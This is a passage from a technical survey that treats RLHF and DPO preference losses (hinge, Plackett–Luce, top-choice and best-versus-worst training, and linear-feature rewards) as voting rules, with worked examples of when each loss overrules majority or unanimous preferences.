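| Total | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The reversal follows from a tie with another alternative. Two voters put B above D and E, so placing B far below D incurs a large loss, and the optimum ties B with E. But everyone prefers E to A, and satisfying those five votes requires A to be a full margin below E, and therefore below B. Lower down, A ties with F, and everyone prefers B to F, which also puts A a full margin below B.

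Cycles of votes show that no other rewards do better. Take one vote for B over D, one for D over E and one for E over B. The three gaps add up to zero, and the loss on each vote is at least 1 minus its gap, so the three losses add up to at least 3. By the same reasoning, any cycle of k votes costs at least k. The profile contains ten cycles that have no vote in common:

- seven pairs of opposite votes: two between A and B, two between B and E, two between A and F, and one between B and D (14 votes)
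- B over D, D over E, E over B (3 votes)
- A over F, F over G, G over A (3 votes)
- A over B, B over F, F over G, G over A (4 votes)

These cycles contain 24 votes, so the total loss over the five voters is at least 24, or 4.8 per voter. Packing cycles this way is the dual of the linear program, and Tatti proves that the value of the best packing always equals the minimum loss.

The cycles also show that every optimum puts B above A. The loss is exactly 24 only if every vote in a cycle has a gap of at most 1 and every other vote has zero loss, and so a gap of at least 1. Some votes for D over B are in cycles and some are not, so D is exactly 1 above B. D is exactly 1 above E for the same reason, so B and E tie. None of the votes for E over A is in a cycle, so E is at least 1 above A, and therefore B is too.

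### How Borda-like is the hinge loss?

In their comparison of losses, An and colleagues label the hinge loss "Borda-like scoring", along with the logistic and exponential losses. They list it as satisfying unanimity and failing the majority axioms. They rely on earlier papers and standard facts about voting for this, and do not prove it separately for the hinge.

The axiom entries are correct for free rewards and balanced data. The hinge loss does not rank A alone in first place in the five-voter profile, and it reverses a majority in the six-response profile.

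The label itself is only loosely true. In the six-response profile, the Borda order is D, E, B, A, F, G, and the hinge loss gives the same order except that it ties E with B and A with F. But Borda scores do not determine the result. Consider two electorates:

| | a over b | b over c | a over c | Borda scores of a, b, c | Hinge result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | 75% | 85% | 60% | 0.675, 0.55, 0.275 | a, b, c |
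| Second electorate | 55% | 65% | 80% | 0.675, 0.55, 0.275 | a and b tied, then c |

The logistic loss produces the same rewards for both electorates. The hinge loss separates a from b only in the first, where the majority between them is larger.

The odd part of the hinge loss explains the difference. It equals −t for gaps t up to 1 and is half as steep beyond that. A majority over a rival within one margin therefore has twice as much influence as an equal majority over a rival farther away. Under the probit and exponential losses, a majority has more influence when the rival is farther away.

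### Rounding off the corner

The ties come from the corner at a gap of 1 and can occur without a conflict between majorities. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study how to rank items by their probability of receiving a positive label, using comparisons of positive with negative cases. They give conditions under which the hinge loss ties two of three items that should be strictly ordered. Probabilities of 50%, 55% and 80% meet these conditions, and the hinge loss ties the first two items. A Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly, so the logistic loss recovers the right order.

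Gao and Zhou prove that in their setting any convex, differentiable and non-increasing loss works if it slopes downwards at zero. They suggest repairing the hinge either by raising it to a power above 1, as the truncated squared loss does, or by replacing its corner with a short curve between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

When voters disagree as they do in the five-voter profile, the curve turns the tie into a reversal. Let s be the push of a single vote, which now falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across the curve. A and B are still close together, so votes between them push at full strength. For the forces on A and on B to cancel,

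0.2 + 0.6 s(r_A − r_C) − 0.4 = 0 and −0.2 + s(r_B − r_C) = 0.

The push is therefore 1/3 on votes for A over C and 1/5 on votes for B over C. A weaker push means a wider gap, so B comes first, 0.27ε above A, however small ε is.

In the two-ranking profile, the rounded hinge has a reversal threshold of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, for any ε below 1, compared with 2/3 for the ordinary hinge. Rounding thus lets a smaller majority put A strictly first, but it replaces the tie with a strict reversal whenever A's majority is between 50% and 61.8%.

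### Margins that depend on the strength of a preference

A loss could require a wider margin when a voter states a stronger preference, rather than a margin of 1 for every vote. Duchi and colleagues studied losses of the form φ(r_i − r_j − h(s)), where s is the recorded strength of the preference for i over j, and h is continuous and increasing with h(0) = 0. No convex φ that is bounded below makes such a loss consistent, even on low-noise data (their Theorem 12).

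The proof uses preferences of equal strength. The margin is then a constant c, and φ(t − c) is another convex function of the gap, so the paper's Lemma 10 for ordinary convex losses applies. In the example, 25% of the votes are for item 1 over 2, 1% for 2 over 3, 50% for 1 over 3 and 24% for 3 over 1. The majority order is 1, 2, 3. The lemma rules out this order whenever the share for 2 over 3 is below 0.24 × 0.25/0.75 = 8%.

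With the hinge loss and a margin of 1, items 2 and 3 tie, one margin below item 1. The loss is 0.49, against 0.72 for the majority order. Separating items 2 and 3 would satisfy 1% of the votes but push item 3 further below item 1, which 24% of the votes oppose. Ordinary preference data do not record strength, so every vote there would have the same margin, as in the proof.

Some current methods take their margins from another source. According to *AMaPO*, a DPO variant called ODPO uses the difference between two responses' scores in an external reward model. Duchi and colleagues' example does not carry over directly, because its proof needs all the margins to be equal, while score differences add up. If item 1 scores c more than item 2 and item 2 scores c more than item 3, item 1 must score 2c more than item 3. These margins also bring in the external model's ranking, so their effect on a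 majority depends on how that model was trained.

### A support vector machine that follows majorities

Rajkumar and Agarwal do use a support vector machine to recover majority rankings, though not by applying the hinge loss to votes. They ask when a method converges, as comparisons accumulate, to the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Their answer depends on three conditions, each weaker than the one before:

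- Bradley–Terry: the comparison shares fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly.
- Low noise: whenever a majority prefers a to b, a has a higher Borda score than b.
- Generalized low noise: each response can be given a weight, positive or negative, so that whenever a majority prefers a to b, a has the higher weighted sum of comparison shares. Equal weights give the low-noise condition.

| Method | Condition under which they prove convergence |
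|---|---|
| Rank centrality, similar to Google's PageRank | Bradley–Terry |
| Least squares (HodgeRank) | Bradley–Terry |
| Borda count on the comparison shares | Low noise |
| Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood | Low noise |
| Their support vector machine | Generalized low noise |

A method can also give the right ranking under conditions other than the one in its row. For example, IPO's squared loss gives the Borda order on balanced data, so it also gives the right ranking under low noise.

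The five-voter profile fails the low-noise condition, since A beats B but has the lower Borda score. It meets the generalized condition with weights of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.1 for C. If a response's share against itself counts as one half, the weighted sums are 0.66 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.05 for C, which matches the majority order.

The support vector machine finds such weights from the data. Each training example is a pair of responses, labeled with the one the majority prefers. Its features are the differences between the two responses' shares against each rival. The machine is trained to classify all the pairs correctly, and the weighted sums of shares then rank the responses.

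A hinge loss on reward gaps instead treats each vote as a training example. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, there are five examples, and no rewards can satisfy them all. The support vector machine gets one example, labelled A. The two dissenting votes still affect the features, but they are no longer separate examples with the opposite label. Under the generalized condition, some weights therefore satisfy every example, so the hinge loss involves no trade-off between examples.

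This condition is easy to meet when the majorities form a ranking. If the matrix of comparison shares is invertible, weights can be chosen to produce any set of scores, including one in the majority order. Some of the weights may have to be negative. In the earlier four-response example, no sampling distribution made IPO reproduce the majority order a, b, c, d, but weights of −11, 10, 0 and −0.75 do. The weighted sums for a and b are then −0.450 and −0.475, so a small sampling error in the shares could reverse their order.

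## Plackett–Luce losses on rankings of several responses

Annotators often rank several responses at once. Developers can split such a ranking into separate comparisons or fit it as a whole with the Plackett–Luce loss, which is the logistic loss when there are only two responses. With more responses, the Plackett–Luce loss still never reverses a preference that all annotators share, provided that they all rank the same responses. Both methods can reverse majority preferences, but not always the same ones.

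### Choices from a shrinking set

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The voter picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is its weight, λ = e^r, divided by the total weight of the responses still available. For three responses,

P(A, B, C) = λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C) · λ_B/(λ_B + λ_C).

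The loss on a ranking is the negative logarithm of this probability. Only ratios of weights matter, so they can always be scaled to sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3.

The model rests on Luce's choice axiom, under which the presence of other objects does not affect the choice of one object over another (Han and Xu, *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, 2023). The model also follows from noisy perception, as the logistic and probit losses do, if the noise on each reward is independent and has a skewed bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, 2012) use this interpretation to treat the fitted ranking as the outcome of a vote, and prove that the log-likelihood is concave, so the loss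 is convex.

*Direct Preference Optimization* notes that DPO can use Plackett–Luce when several ranked answers are available. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in every factor of the Plackett–Luce product, as it does with pairs. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) trains a model this way on ranked video captions.

### Whole rankings, all pairs or only the top choice

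For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers split every ranking into all its pairs and used the logistic loss. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and when the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together. Lambert explains that averaging over those pairs also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss.

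Lambert says the Starling models used the full Plackett–Luce likelihood instead of splitting rankings into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on robot learning, points out that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

A third option is to ask only for the best response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four continuations of a text. The loss was the negative logarithm of the first factor in the Plackett–Luce product, which does not depend on the order of the other three continuations.

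### What correct-model results establish

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the full likelihood with pair-splitting. They assume that every ranking comes from a Plackett–Luce model whose true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, both methods recover the true weights as rankings accumulate (Theorems 4.1 and 4.2), but the full likelihood has the smaller asymptotic variance (Theorem 4.3). Their finite-sample error bound is worse for the full likelihood because it contains an extra factor that grows with K, but they attribute that factor to a loose analysis.

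Pair-splitting works even though it treats the pairs from one ranking as independent. Han and Xu use ranks to explain why. The fitted rewards make each response's expected rank equal its observed rank, on average over the rankings that include it (Proposition 3.3). Under the true rewards, these two averages agree in expectation even though the pairs are dependent. When everyone ranks the same responses, average rank is equivalent to the Borda score, so this is the same Borda result as for the logistic loss.

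None of this shows how the two methods handle real disagreement. If one Plackett–Luce model produced all the rankings, a response with a higher true reward would win a majority against every response with a lower one and would also have a higher Borda score, so the methods would have no conflict to resolve differently. The five-voter profile cannot come from such a model because its shares do not fit Bradley–Terry, so each method converges to its own best approximation. Adding voters with the same mix of opinions makes each approximation more precise but does not bring the two together.

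Real rankings depart from the Plackett–Luce model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that, with enough data, a model with normal noise fitted rankings from both a public election and a survey of sushi preferences better than Plackett–Luce did.

### Why unanimous preferences survive

Suppose every voter ranks all K responses and places a above b, but the fitted weight of a is lower than that of b. Swapping the two weights makes every voter's ranking more probable, so the original weights cannot be optimal.

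To see why, number the responses by their position in one voter's ranking. The probability of that ranking is

λ_1 λ_2 … λ_K / [(λ_1 + … + λ_K)(λ_2 + … + λ_K) … (λ_K)].

The last factor in the denominator cancels λ_K, since the voter has no choice at the final stage. The exchange does not change the product in the numerator. It also leaves most of the denominators alone:

- Up to and including a's position, each denominator contains both weights, so its sum stays the same.
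- After a's position and up to b's, each denominator contains b's weight but not a's. The exchange makes b's weight smaller, so these denominators fall.
- After b's position, the denominators contain neither weight.

At least one denominator falls, and none rises. For example, if a voter ranks a, x, b, and these responses have weights of 1, 1 and 2, the ranking has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Exchanging the weights of a and b raises the probability to 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

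A tie is not optimal either. If the rewards are equal, raising r_a slightly and lowering r_b by the same amount leaves the denominators that contain both weights unchanged to first order and reduces those that contain only b's weight, so the likelihood rises. At any finite optimum of the full likelihood, r_a is therefore strictly greater than r_b. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that a finite optimum exists under the same chain-of-wins condition as for pairs.

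### The full likelihood overrules a larger majority

In the five-voter profile, the best weights are 0.324 for A, 0.530 for B and 0.146 for C. B ranks first, although three of the five voters rank A first. B's lead over A is 0.49 on the reward scale, compared with 0.31 under pair-splitting. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five ballots, with colors as candidates, to criticize the Borda order that ordinary RLHF gives.)

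For a general share p, the weights follow from a simple condition. Leaving out the forced final pick, the model's expected number of picks for each response must equal the number that voters made. With weights that sum to 1, this gives for A and B

λ_A + (1 − p) λ_A/(λ_A + λ_C) = p,

λ_B + p λ_B/(λ_B + λ_C) = 1.

In the first equation, A is available to every voter at the first stage, and again at the second stage to the fraction 1 − p of voters who picked B first. Only the remaining fraction p pick A before the final stage. In the second equation, every voter picks B at either the first or the second stage.

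At the reversal threshold, A and B have the same weight x, and C has 1 − 2x. The first equation becomes p = 2x − x², and the second becomes p = (1 − x)²/x. Equating them gives x³ − x² − 2x + 1 = 0. The only solution with positive weights is x ≈ 0.445, so p ≈ 0.692.

This threshold is higher than the 2/3 for pair-splitting, so the two methods can produce different winners. If 17 voters rank A, B, C and 8 rank B, C, A, pair-splitting puts A ahead of B by 0.06, in line with the 68% majority who prefer A to B. The full likelihood, though statistically more efficient, puts B ahead by 0.07, with weights of 0.457 for B, 0.428 for A and 0.115 for C. The margins are small, but they would be the same with 17,000 and 8,000 voters.

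### Top and bottom places

Reversing every ballot gives three voters who rank C, B, A and two who rank A, C, B. The majority order is C, B, A. Borda points are 8 for C, 4 for A and 3 for B, so pair-splitting puts A above B, although a majority prefers B to A. The full likelihood gives weights of 0.683 to C, 0.179 to B and 0.138 to A, which matches the majority order.

No loss on reward gaps between pairs can behave this way. Reversing the ballots exchanges the winner and loser of every comparison, and changing the sign of every reward undoes the exchange. The fitted ranking therefore reverses, and the threshold stays the same. For Plackett–Luce, suppose a share p of voters rank C, B, A and the rest rank A, C, B, and that A and B have the same weight y. The condition for A is now y + p/2 = 1 − p, so y = 1 − 3p/2. Substituting this into the condition for C gives 3p² + 2p − 2 = 0, so p = (√7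 − 1)/3, or about 0.549, and a majority of 55% is enough to put B above A.

The asymmetry arises because a voter's first-ranked response takes part in only one choice, while the last-ranked response takes part in every choice and loses them all. If training starts from equal rewards on three responses, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for the first-ranked response, 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for the second and −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6 for the last. Up to scale and a constant, this is a points system of 3, 2 and 0, whereas Borda gives 2, 1 and 0. Moving from last place to second therefore adds twice as many points as moving from second to first.

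With K responses, the difference in push between position j and the next is 1/(K − j). With nine responses, moving from ninth place to eighth adds eight times as much push as moving from second to first. These values apply only at the start of training. For three responses, the 3–2–0 points alone would give thresholds of 0.75 and 0.60, but the rewards change during training and lower the thresholds to 0.692 and 0.549.

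In the five-voter profile, A loses the lead because two voters rank it last and none rank B last. On the reversed ballots, three voters rank A last and two rank B last, which helps B.

A developer could also model each ballot from the bottom up, as if voters repeatedly eliminated the worst remaining response. For the five-voter profile, this means fitting the reversed ballots and then reversing the resulting order, which gives the majority order A, B, C. So an assumption about how voters arrive at their rankings can decide the winner, even though the ballots contain no evidence for or against it. Bottom-up fitting doesn't always recover the majority order, because on the reversed ballots it ranks A above B although the majority prefers B.

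### Training on the top choice

If voters report only their favorite from the full set, the loss is smallest when each weight equals the share of voters who chose that response. In the five-voter profile, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. C gets 0, so its reward falls without limit unless training includes a penalty. Ranking responses by these weights is plurality voting, which Ge and colleagues call "probably the most ubiquitous voting rule in the world".

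Splitting each top choice into pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others, gives the same rewards here under the logistic loss. If shares s_a and s_b of the voters chose a and b, then a beats b in the ratio s_a to s_b, and the Bradley–Terry model can match these ratios on every pair at once.

Plurality ranks A first whenever more than half of the voters do, so it gets the five-voter profile right. It ignores everything below first place, however. Suppose that voters have these rankings:

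| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, c, a |
| 25% | c, b, a |

Response b beats a by 60 to 40 and c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40. Pair-splitting and the full likelihood both give the majority order, which is b, c, a. Top-choice training gives a, b, c, ranking a first even though it loses to both other responses.

Here b and c divide the voters who dislike a. If the developer had left c out, b would have beaten a by 60 to 40. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) lists this as a general failure of plurality, since removing a losing option can change the winner. This vote-splitting also breaks Luce's axiom, because the odds of b against a fall from 60:40 to 35:40 when c is added. A language model can create the same problem by writing two similar good answers and a distinctive worse one.

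Plurality also does poorly on average utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) compares the best possible average utility with what each voting rule achieves when voters follow the Plackett–Luce model. Borda and Copeland (which ranks candidates by their number of majority wins) have much better guarantees than plurality.

Top-choice training cannot reverse a unanimous preference when everyone chooses from the full set, because if all voters prefer a to b, nobody picks b. But it often leaves ties, since a may also go unpicked. With a penalty on squared rewards, all responses that nobody picks get the same reward.

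People can disagree a great deal about which response is best. In the 2019 study, the researchers picked the same response as the hired labelers 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. The method is still used in *STAIF* (2026), which teaches models to follow complex instructions by training on one best response against a set of unranked others.

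### Keeping only the best and the worst

Tang and Feng (2025) write in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies take another shortcut, scoring several responses with a reward model and keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair.

Comparing only the best response with the worst distorts rewards even when the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Suppose three responses have true weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first should beat the second by 2 to 1, but among rankings that put one of them at the top and the other at the bottom, the first wins by 10 to 3. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves that a way of splitting rankings into pairs recovers the true rewards only if it compares the response at a given position with every response below it, weighting those pairs equally, or combines several such sets of pairs. Using all pairs meets this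 condition, as does comparing the top response with each of the others. Comparing only the best with the worst does not meet it when there are three or more responses.

When voters disagree, the effect can be drastic. In the two-ranking profile, voters with the ranking A, B, C contribute only "A over C", and the others contribute only "B over A". If 99 voters in 100 rank A first, the one dissenter supplies the only comparison of A with B. The order B, A, C satisfies every retained pair, so without a penalty any decreasing loss puts B above A. The studies that Tang and Feng describe avoid this problem because a single reward model ranks everything. The problem would arise if a developer applied the same shortcut to rankings from different people.

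The next table gives the share of voters the majority must reach before each method follows it. In the first column, the majority ranks A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A. The second column reverses every ballot, so the majority ranks C, B, A and the rest rank A, C, B. For a method that always followed the majority, the share would be just over 0.5 in both columns.

| Training data and loss | To put A above B | To put B above A on reversed ballots |
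|---|---|---|
| All pairs, logistic loss | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Whole ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 0.692 | 0.549 |
| Top choice only | 0.5 | No share is enough |
| Best against worst, logistic loss | No share is enough | No share is enough |

On the reversed ballots, nobody ranks B first, so top-choice training never puts it above A.

### When voters rank different responses

The unanimity proof works only if every ranking includes both a and b. If some voters rank b without a, the exchange lowers b's weight in those rankings and may make them less probable. The earlier example with four voters and uneven pairs applies here too, because a pair is a ranking with K = 2.

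The guarantee still holds if the developer balances the sets so that, for each voter and each group of rivals, a appears with that group as often as b does. A voter who prefers a to b ranks a at least as high among those rivals as they rank b. Exchanging the weights of a and b therefore cannot make the ranking with a and the ranking with b jointly less probable, and it makes every ranking that includes both a and b more probable. Drawing the K responses at random for each voter balances the sets on average.

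Which responses are shown together also affects whether the majority's preference is reversed. In the five-voter profile, suppose that some voters, drawn equally from both camps, rank all three responses and the others compare only A with B. Fitting the full likelihood puts A first if fewer than 44% of voters rank all three. Splitting the rankings into pairs and weighting every pair equally raises this limit to 50%.

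A labeler's influence also depends on how many responses they rank. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs and a ranking of four contains 6, so without averaging, a labeler who ranks nine has six times the influence of one who ranks four. Under the full likelihood, the ranking of nine contains eight choices and the ranking of four contains three. Averaging the pairs within each prompt gives the two labelers equal weight, but each of the first labeler's comparisons then counts for less.

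Han and Xu prove that the full likelihood, pair-splitting and top-choice training all recover the true rewards from sets of different sizes, if the Plackett–Luce model is correct and enough comparisons connect the responses. For their horse-racing data, with up to 14 horses per race, they avoid the full likelihood because computing its standard errors would require summing over all possible finishing orders.

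Voters may also leave some responses unordered. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains that pair-splitting can then fail even with unlimited data from a correct model. Suppose each voter reports only which response is in third place, with two unordered responses above it and the rest below. Using all the implied pairs gives biased rewards. Comparing the third response only with those below it removes the bias but discards some information.

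### Recent listwise methods

Axiomatic studies of preference losses have focused on pairs of responses. Noothigattu and colleagues began this line of work, Ge and colleagues moved it to feature-based rewards, and Hollender and Kraiczy continue it. Researchers mostly evaluate listwise training methods by accuracy, data efficiency and benchmark scores, so the methods' voting properties have to be worked out from their formulas.

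Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use unanimity as the training signal. Their method, POLPO, runs several automatic checks on each response, such as the tests for a computer program. It ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more, and it leaves all other pairs unordered. POLPO then maximizes the total Plackett–Luce probability of all complete rankings consistent with this partial order. If a ranks above b, every ranking in that total puts a above b. By the exchange argument, if b had the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would raise the probability of each of these rankings, so with free rewards POLPO cannot reverse the preference on a given set of responses.

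In a small program-writing task, POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after 96,000 to 100,000 samples. Training on the fraction of checks passed often failed to reach 90% within 512,000 samples. In one setting, this training passed 98.07% of checks on average after 153,600 samples, but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. If the checks are treated as voters, this resembles a compromise that satisfies nearly all voters but disregards one.

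Tang and Feng replace Plackett–Luce with a model in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a central one. Their loss for a complete ranking sums a sigmoid penalty over pairs of adjacent responses, with larger weights near the top. For three responses, the penalty is up to 2 for contradicting a voter's order of first and second place, and up to 1 for second and third. The loss has no term for first and third place because they are not adjacent.

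This loss can overrule a majority in the opposite direction from Plackett–Luce. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A. As the reward gaps grow, the order A, B, C has a total loss of 3, because each of the three B, C, A voters loses only the comparison of C with A. The order B, C, A has a total loss of 4, because each of the other two voters loses the comparison of A with B. The loss so favors A, B, C, although three of the five voters rank B, C, A. In the two-ranking profile, its reversal threshold is 1/3. The version for top choices gives plurality.

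Other methods keep the shared reward but change how much each part of a ranking counts. LiPO, which *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes as a rank-aware listwise loss, weights each pair by its effect on a target ranking metric. The pairs then have unequal weights, so the Borda result does not carry over. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for errors in the ranking labels by adding a correction for the worst possible ranking of the same responses, which is the reverse of the model's own order. The loss on that ranking depends on the set of rewards but not on which response has which reward, so swapping two rewards leaves it unchanged and the unanimity argument still holds.

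Rankings can also carry information about the strength of preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies Plackett–Luce to comparisons instead of responses, ranking them by how quickly each annotator decided. A fast decision suggests a strong preference and should produce a larger reward gap. In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. In the five-voter profile, response times could help show whether the voters' preference for B over C is strong, which the ballots don't show. This would depend on response times tracking preference strength. Because some people are faster than others, the method compares times only within groups, such as a single annotator's answers.

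*MoPLEx* (2026) replaces the single shared reward with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. On the five-voter profile, two models, one for each camp, could fit the two rankings as closely as desired. Neither camp's preferences would then distort the other's rewards, but the developer would still need a rule for choosing a response when the two models disagree.

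## When rewards are computed from features

A reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features, using the same weights for every response. The swap argument for unanimity can then fail, because changing the weights to swap two responses' rewards may also change the rewards of other responses.

Suppose responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the reward is θ₁ times the first feature plus θ₂ times the second. The reward of c is then 0 for any weights. The rewards of a and b determine both weights, since θ₁ = r_a − r_b and θ₂ = 2r_b − r_a. The weights determine the reward of any fourth response, so exchanging its reward with c's would also mean changing the reward of a or b.

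Hollender and Kraiczy point out that three responses can have any reward gaps if they do not lie on one line, so the logistic loss still satisfies unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* shows that with d features and at most d + 1 responses in general position, every ranking can be produced by some choice of weights. With more responses, reversals become possible.

### A theorem for convex losses

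Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects nearly every loss in use. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a nonnegative loss ℓ with inf ℓ(x) < ℓ(0) that is either

- nondecreasing and weakly convex, or
- strictly convex, and possibly nonmonotone.

Any rule that minimizes such a loss over linear-feature rewards fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. For each axiom, there are some responses, features and voters for which the learned ranking breaks it. This holds even when every voter ranks every response and each voter's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

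The argument x is the loser's reward minus the winner's, so ℓ(x) = φ(−x).

| Loss | ℓ(x) | ℓ(0) | Nondecreasing | Strictly convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^x) | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| Probit | −log Φ(−x) | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| Exponential | e^x | 1 | yes | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + x) | 1 | yes | no |
| Squared | (1 + x)² | 1 | no | yes |

These losses all have an infimum of 0, so they meet the first condition, which excludes losses such as max(0, x) that all-zero weights would minimize. The logistic, probit and exponential losses satisfy both clauses. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so it is only weakly convex and qualifies through the first clause. IPO's squared loss falls until x = −1 and then rises, so it satisfies only the second clause. The truncated squared loss satisfies the first.

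With some features, no choice of weights can produce the majority order. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features, in which one response sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) and six others sit one unit from the origin along the axes, in both directions. In pairwise majority votes among three voters, the first response beats each of the others. Its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute value. One of the other six always has a reward equal to that largest absolute value, so no weights can rank the first response on top. Their majority axiom therefore applies only when some weights produce the majority order. In the theorem's construction, a ranking that satisfies both axioms is available and minimizing the loss selects a different one, so the theorem does not depend on cases like this example.

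### Six responses and four voters

The construction starts from a, b and c above. A share p of the voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. Each response then gets a near-copy. The copies a′ and b′ are shifted by (−ε, 0), and c′ is shifted by (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1.

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2. Three voters have weights of (1, 3) and one has (−1, 0). The last column gives the rewards that minimize the logistic loss over all fifteen pairs.

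| Response | Features | Value to three voters | Value to one voter | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voters disagree on fourteen of the fifteen pairs, and the learned rewards match the majority on all fourteen. On the remaining pair, every voter prefers c′ to c, but the learned rewards rank c above c′, so they violate the majority order as well as unanimity.

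The learned weights are 0.71 on the first feature and 0.08 on the second. Among the original three responses, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c by the same majority, and the loss is smallest when b's reward is halfway between the other two. The first feature alone can produce this even spacing. Response c′ has less of the first feature than c, but half that amount more of the second. Three voters prefer c′ because they value the second feature three times as much as the first, and the fourth prefers it because it has less of the first feature. The learned weights give c′ a lower reward than c.

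The comparison of c′ with c has little influence because the two responses are close. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes such a pair as lying along a weak direction of the overall fit. Even the best weights that tie c′ with c would reduce the loss on that comparison by only 0.03 per voter, while adding nearly four times that amount on the other fourteen comparisons.

The other losses reverse the same pair. The gap between c and c′ is 0.04 under the probit loss, 0.03 under the exponential and squared losses, and 0.10 under the hinge. The truncated squared loss gives the same weights as the squared loss because no fitted gap exceeds 1.

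The general proof requires a share p at which every set of optimal rewards for the original three responses ranks a above b, so that θ₁ > 0. Any contested majority is enough if the loss is strictly convex and has its minimum on the correct side of zero. The hinge loss requires p above 2/3, because a tie between a and b is also optimal at smaller majorities. If three in five voters hold the first ranking, the hinge loss puts c′ above c by 0.04, while the logistic loss still reverses them.

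Given θ₁ > 0, we can choose δ small enough that −θ₁ + δθ₂ is negative. As ε shrinks, the total loss approaches four times the loss on the original three responses plus a constant, so the learned weights approach the original ones. Therefore, c′ ranks below c when ε is small enough.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes a correctable slip in the published proof. Ge and colleagues give the majority's weights as (1, 1), but a voter with those weights would prefer c to c′. Weights of (1, K) produce the intended ranking whenever K exceeds 1/δ, so the example uses (1, 3).

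### The cone of the voters' weights

There is a geometric test for reversals of this kind. The voters have weight vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and a voter with vector v prefers y to z when the dot product v · (y − z) is positive. The voters' cone is the set of all linear combinations of the vᵢ with nonnegative coefficients.

If the learned vector θ is nonzero and in the cone, it respects every unanimous preference. When every voter prefers y to z, the voters' own products are all positive, and θ · (y − z) is a sum of them with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero, so it is positive too.

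If θ is outside the cone, some plane through the origin separates it from the cone, so there is a direction x with vᵢ · x ≥ 0 for every voter and θ · x < 0. If there is also a direction that every voter strictly likes, tilting x slightly towards it makes every vᵢ · x strictly positive and keeps θ · x negative. Moving any response a short way along x then produces a response that every voter prefers but that has a lower reward. Hollender and Kraiczy use this reasoning to prove one of their results.

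In the example, the cone contains the vectors at angles from 72° to 180°, measured counterclockwise from the first-feature axis. The learned vector is outside it, at 6.5°. All four voters like every move at an angle between 90° and 162°, but the learned reward falls for every move in that range beyond 96.5°, so it has the wrong sign for about nine tenths of the moves they all like. The training data contain such a reversal only when two responses differ in a direction between 96.5° and 162°, and the example includes the near-copy c′ to supply such a pair.

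Minimizing a loss on comparisons need not keep θ inside the cone, because the voters' weights cannot be determined from their rankings. If the three majority voters had weights (1, 30), they would rank the six responses the same way, and training would give the same θ.

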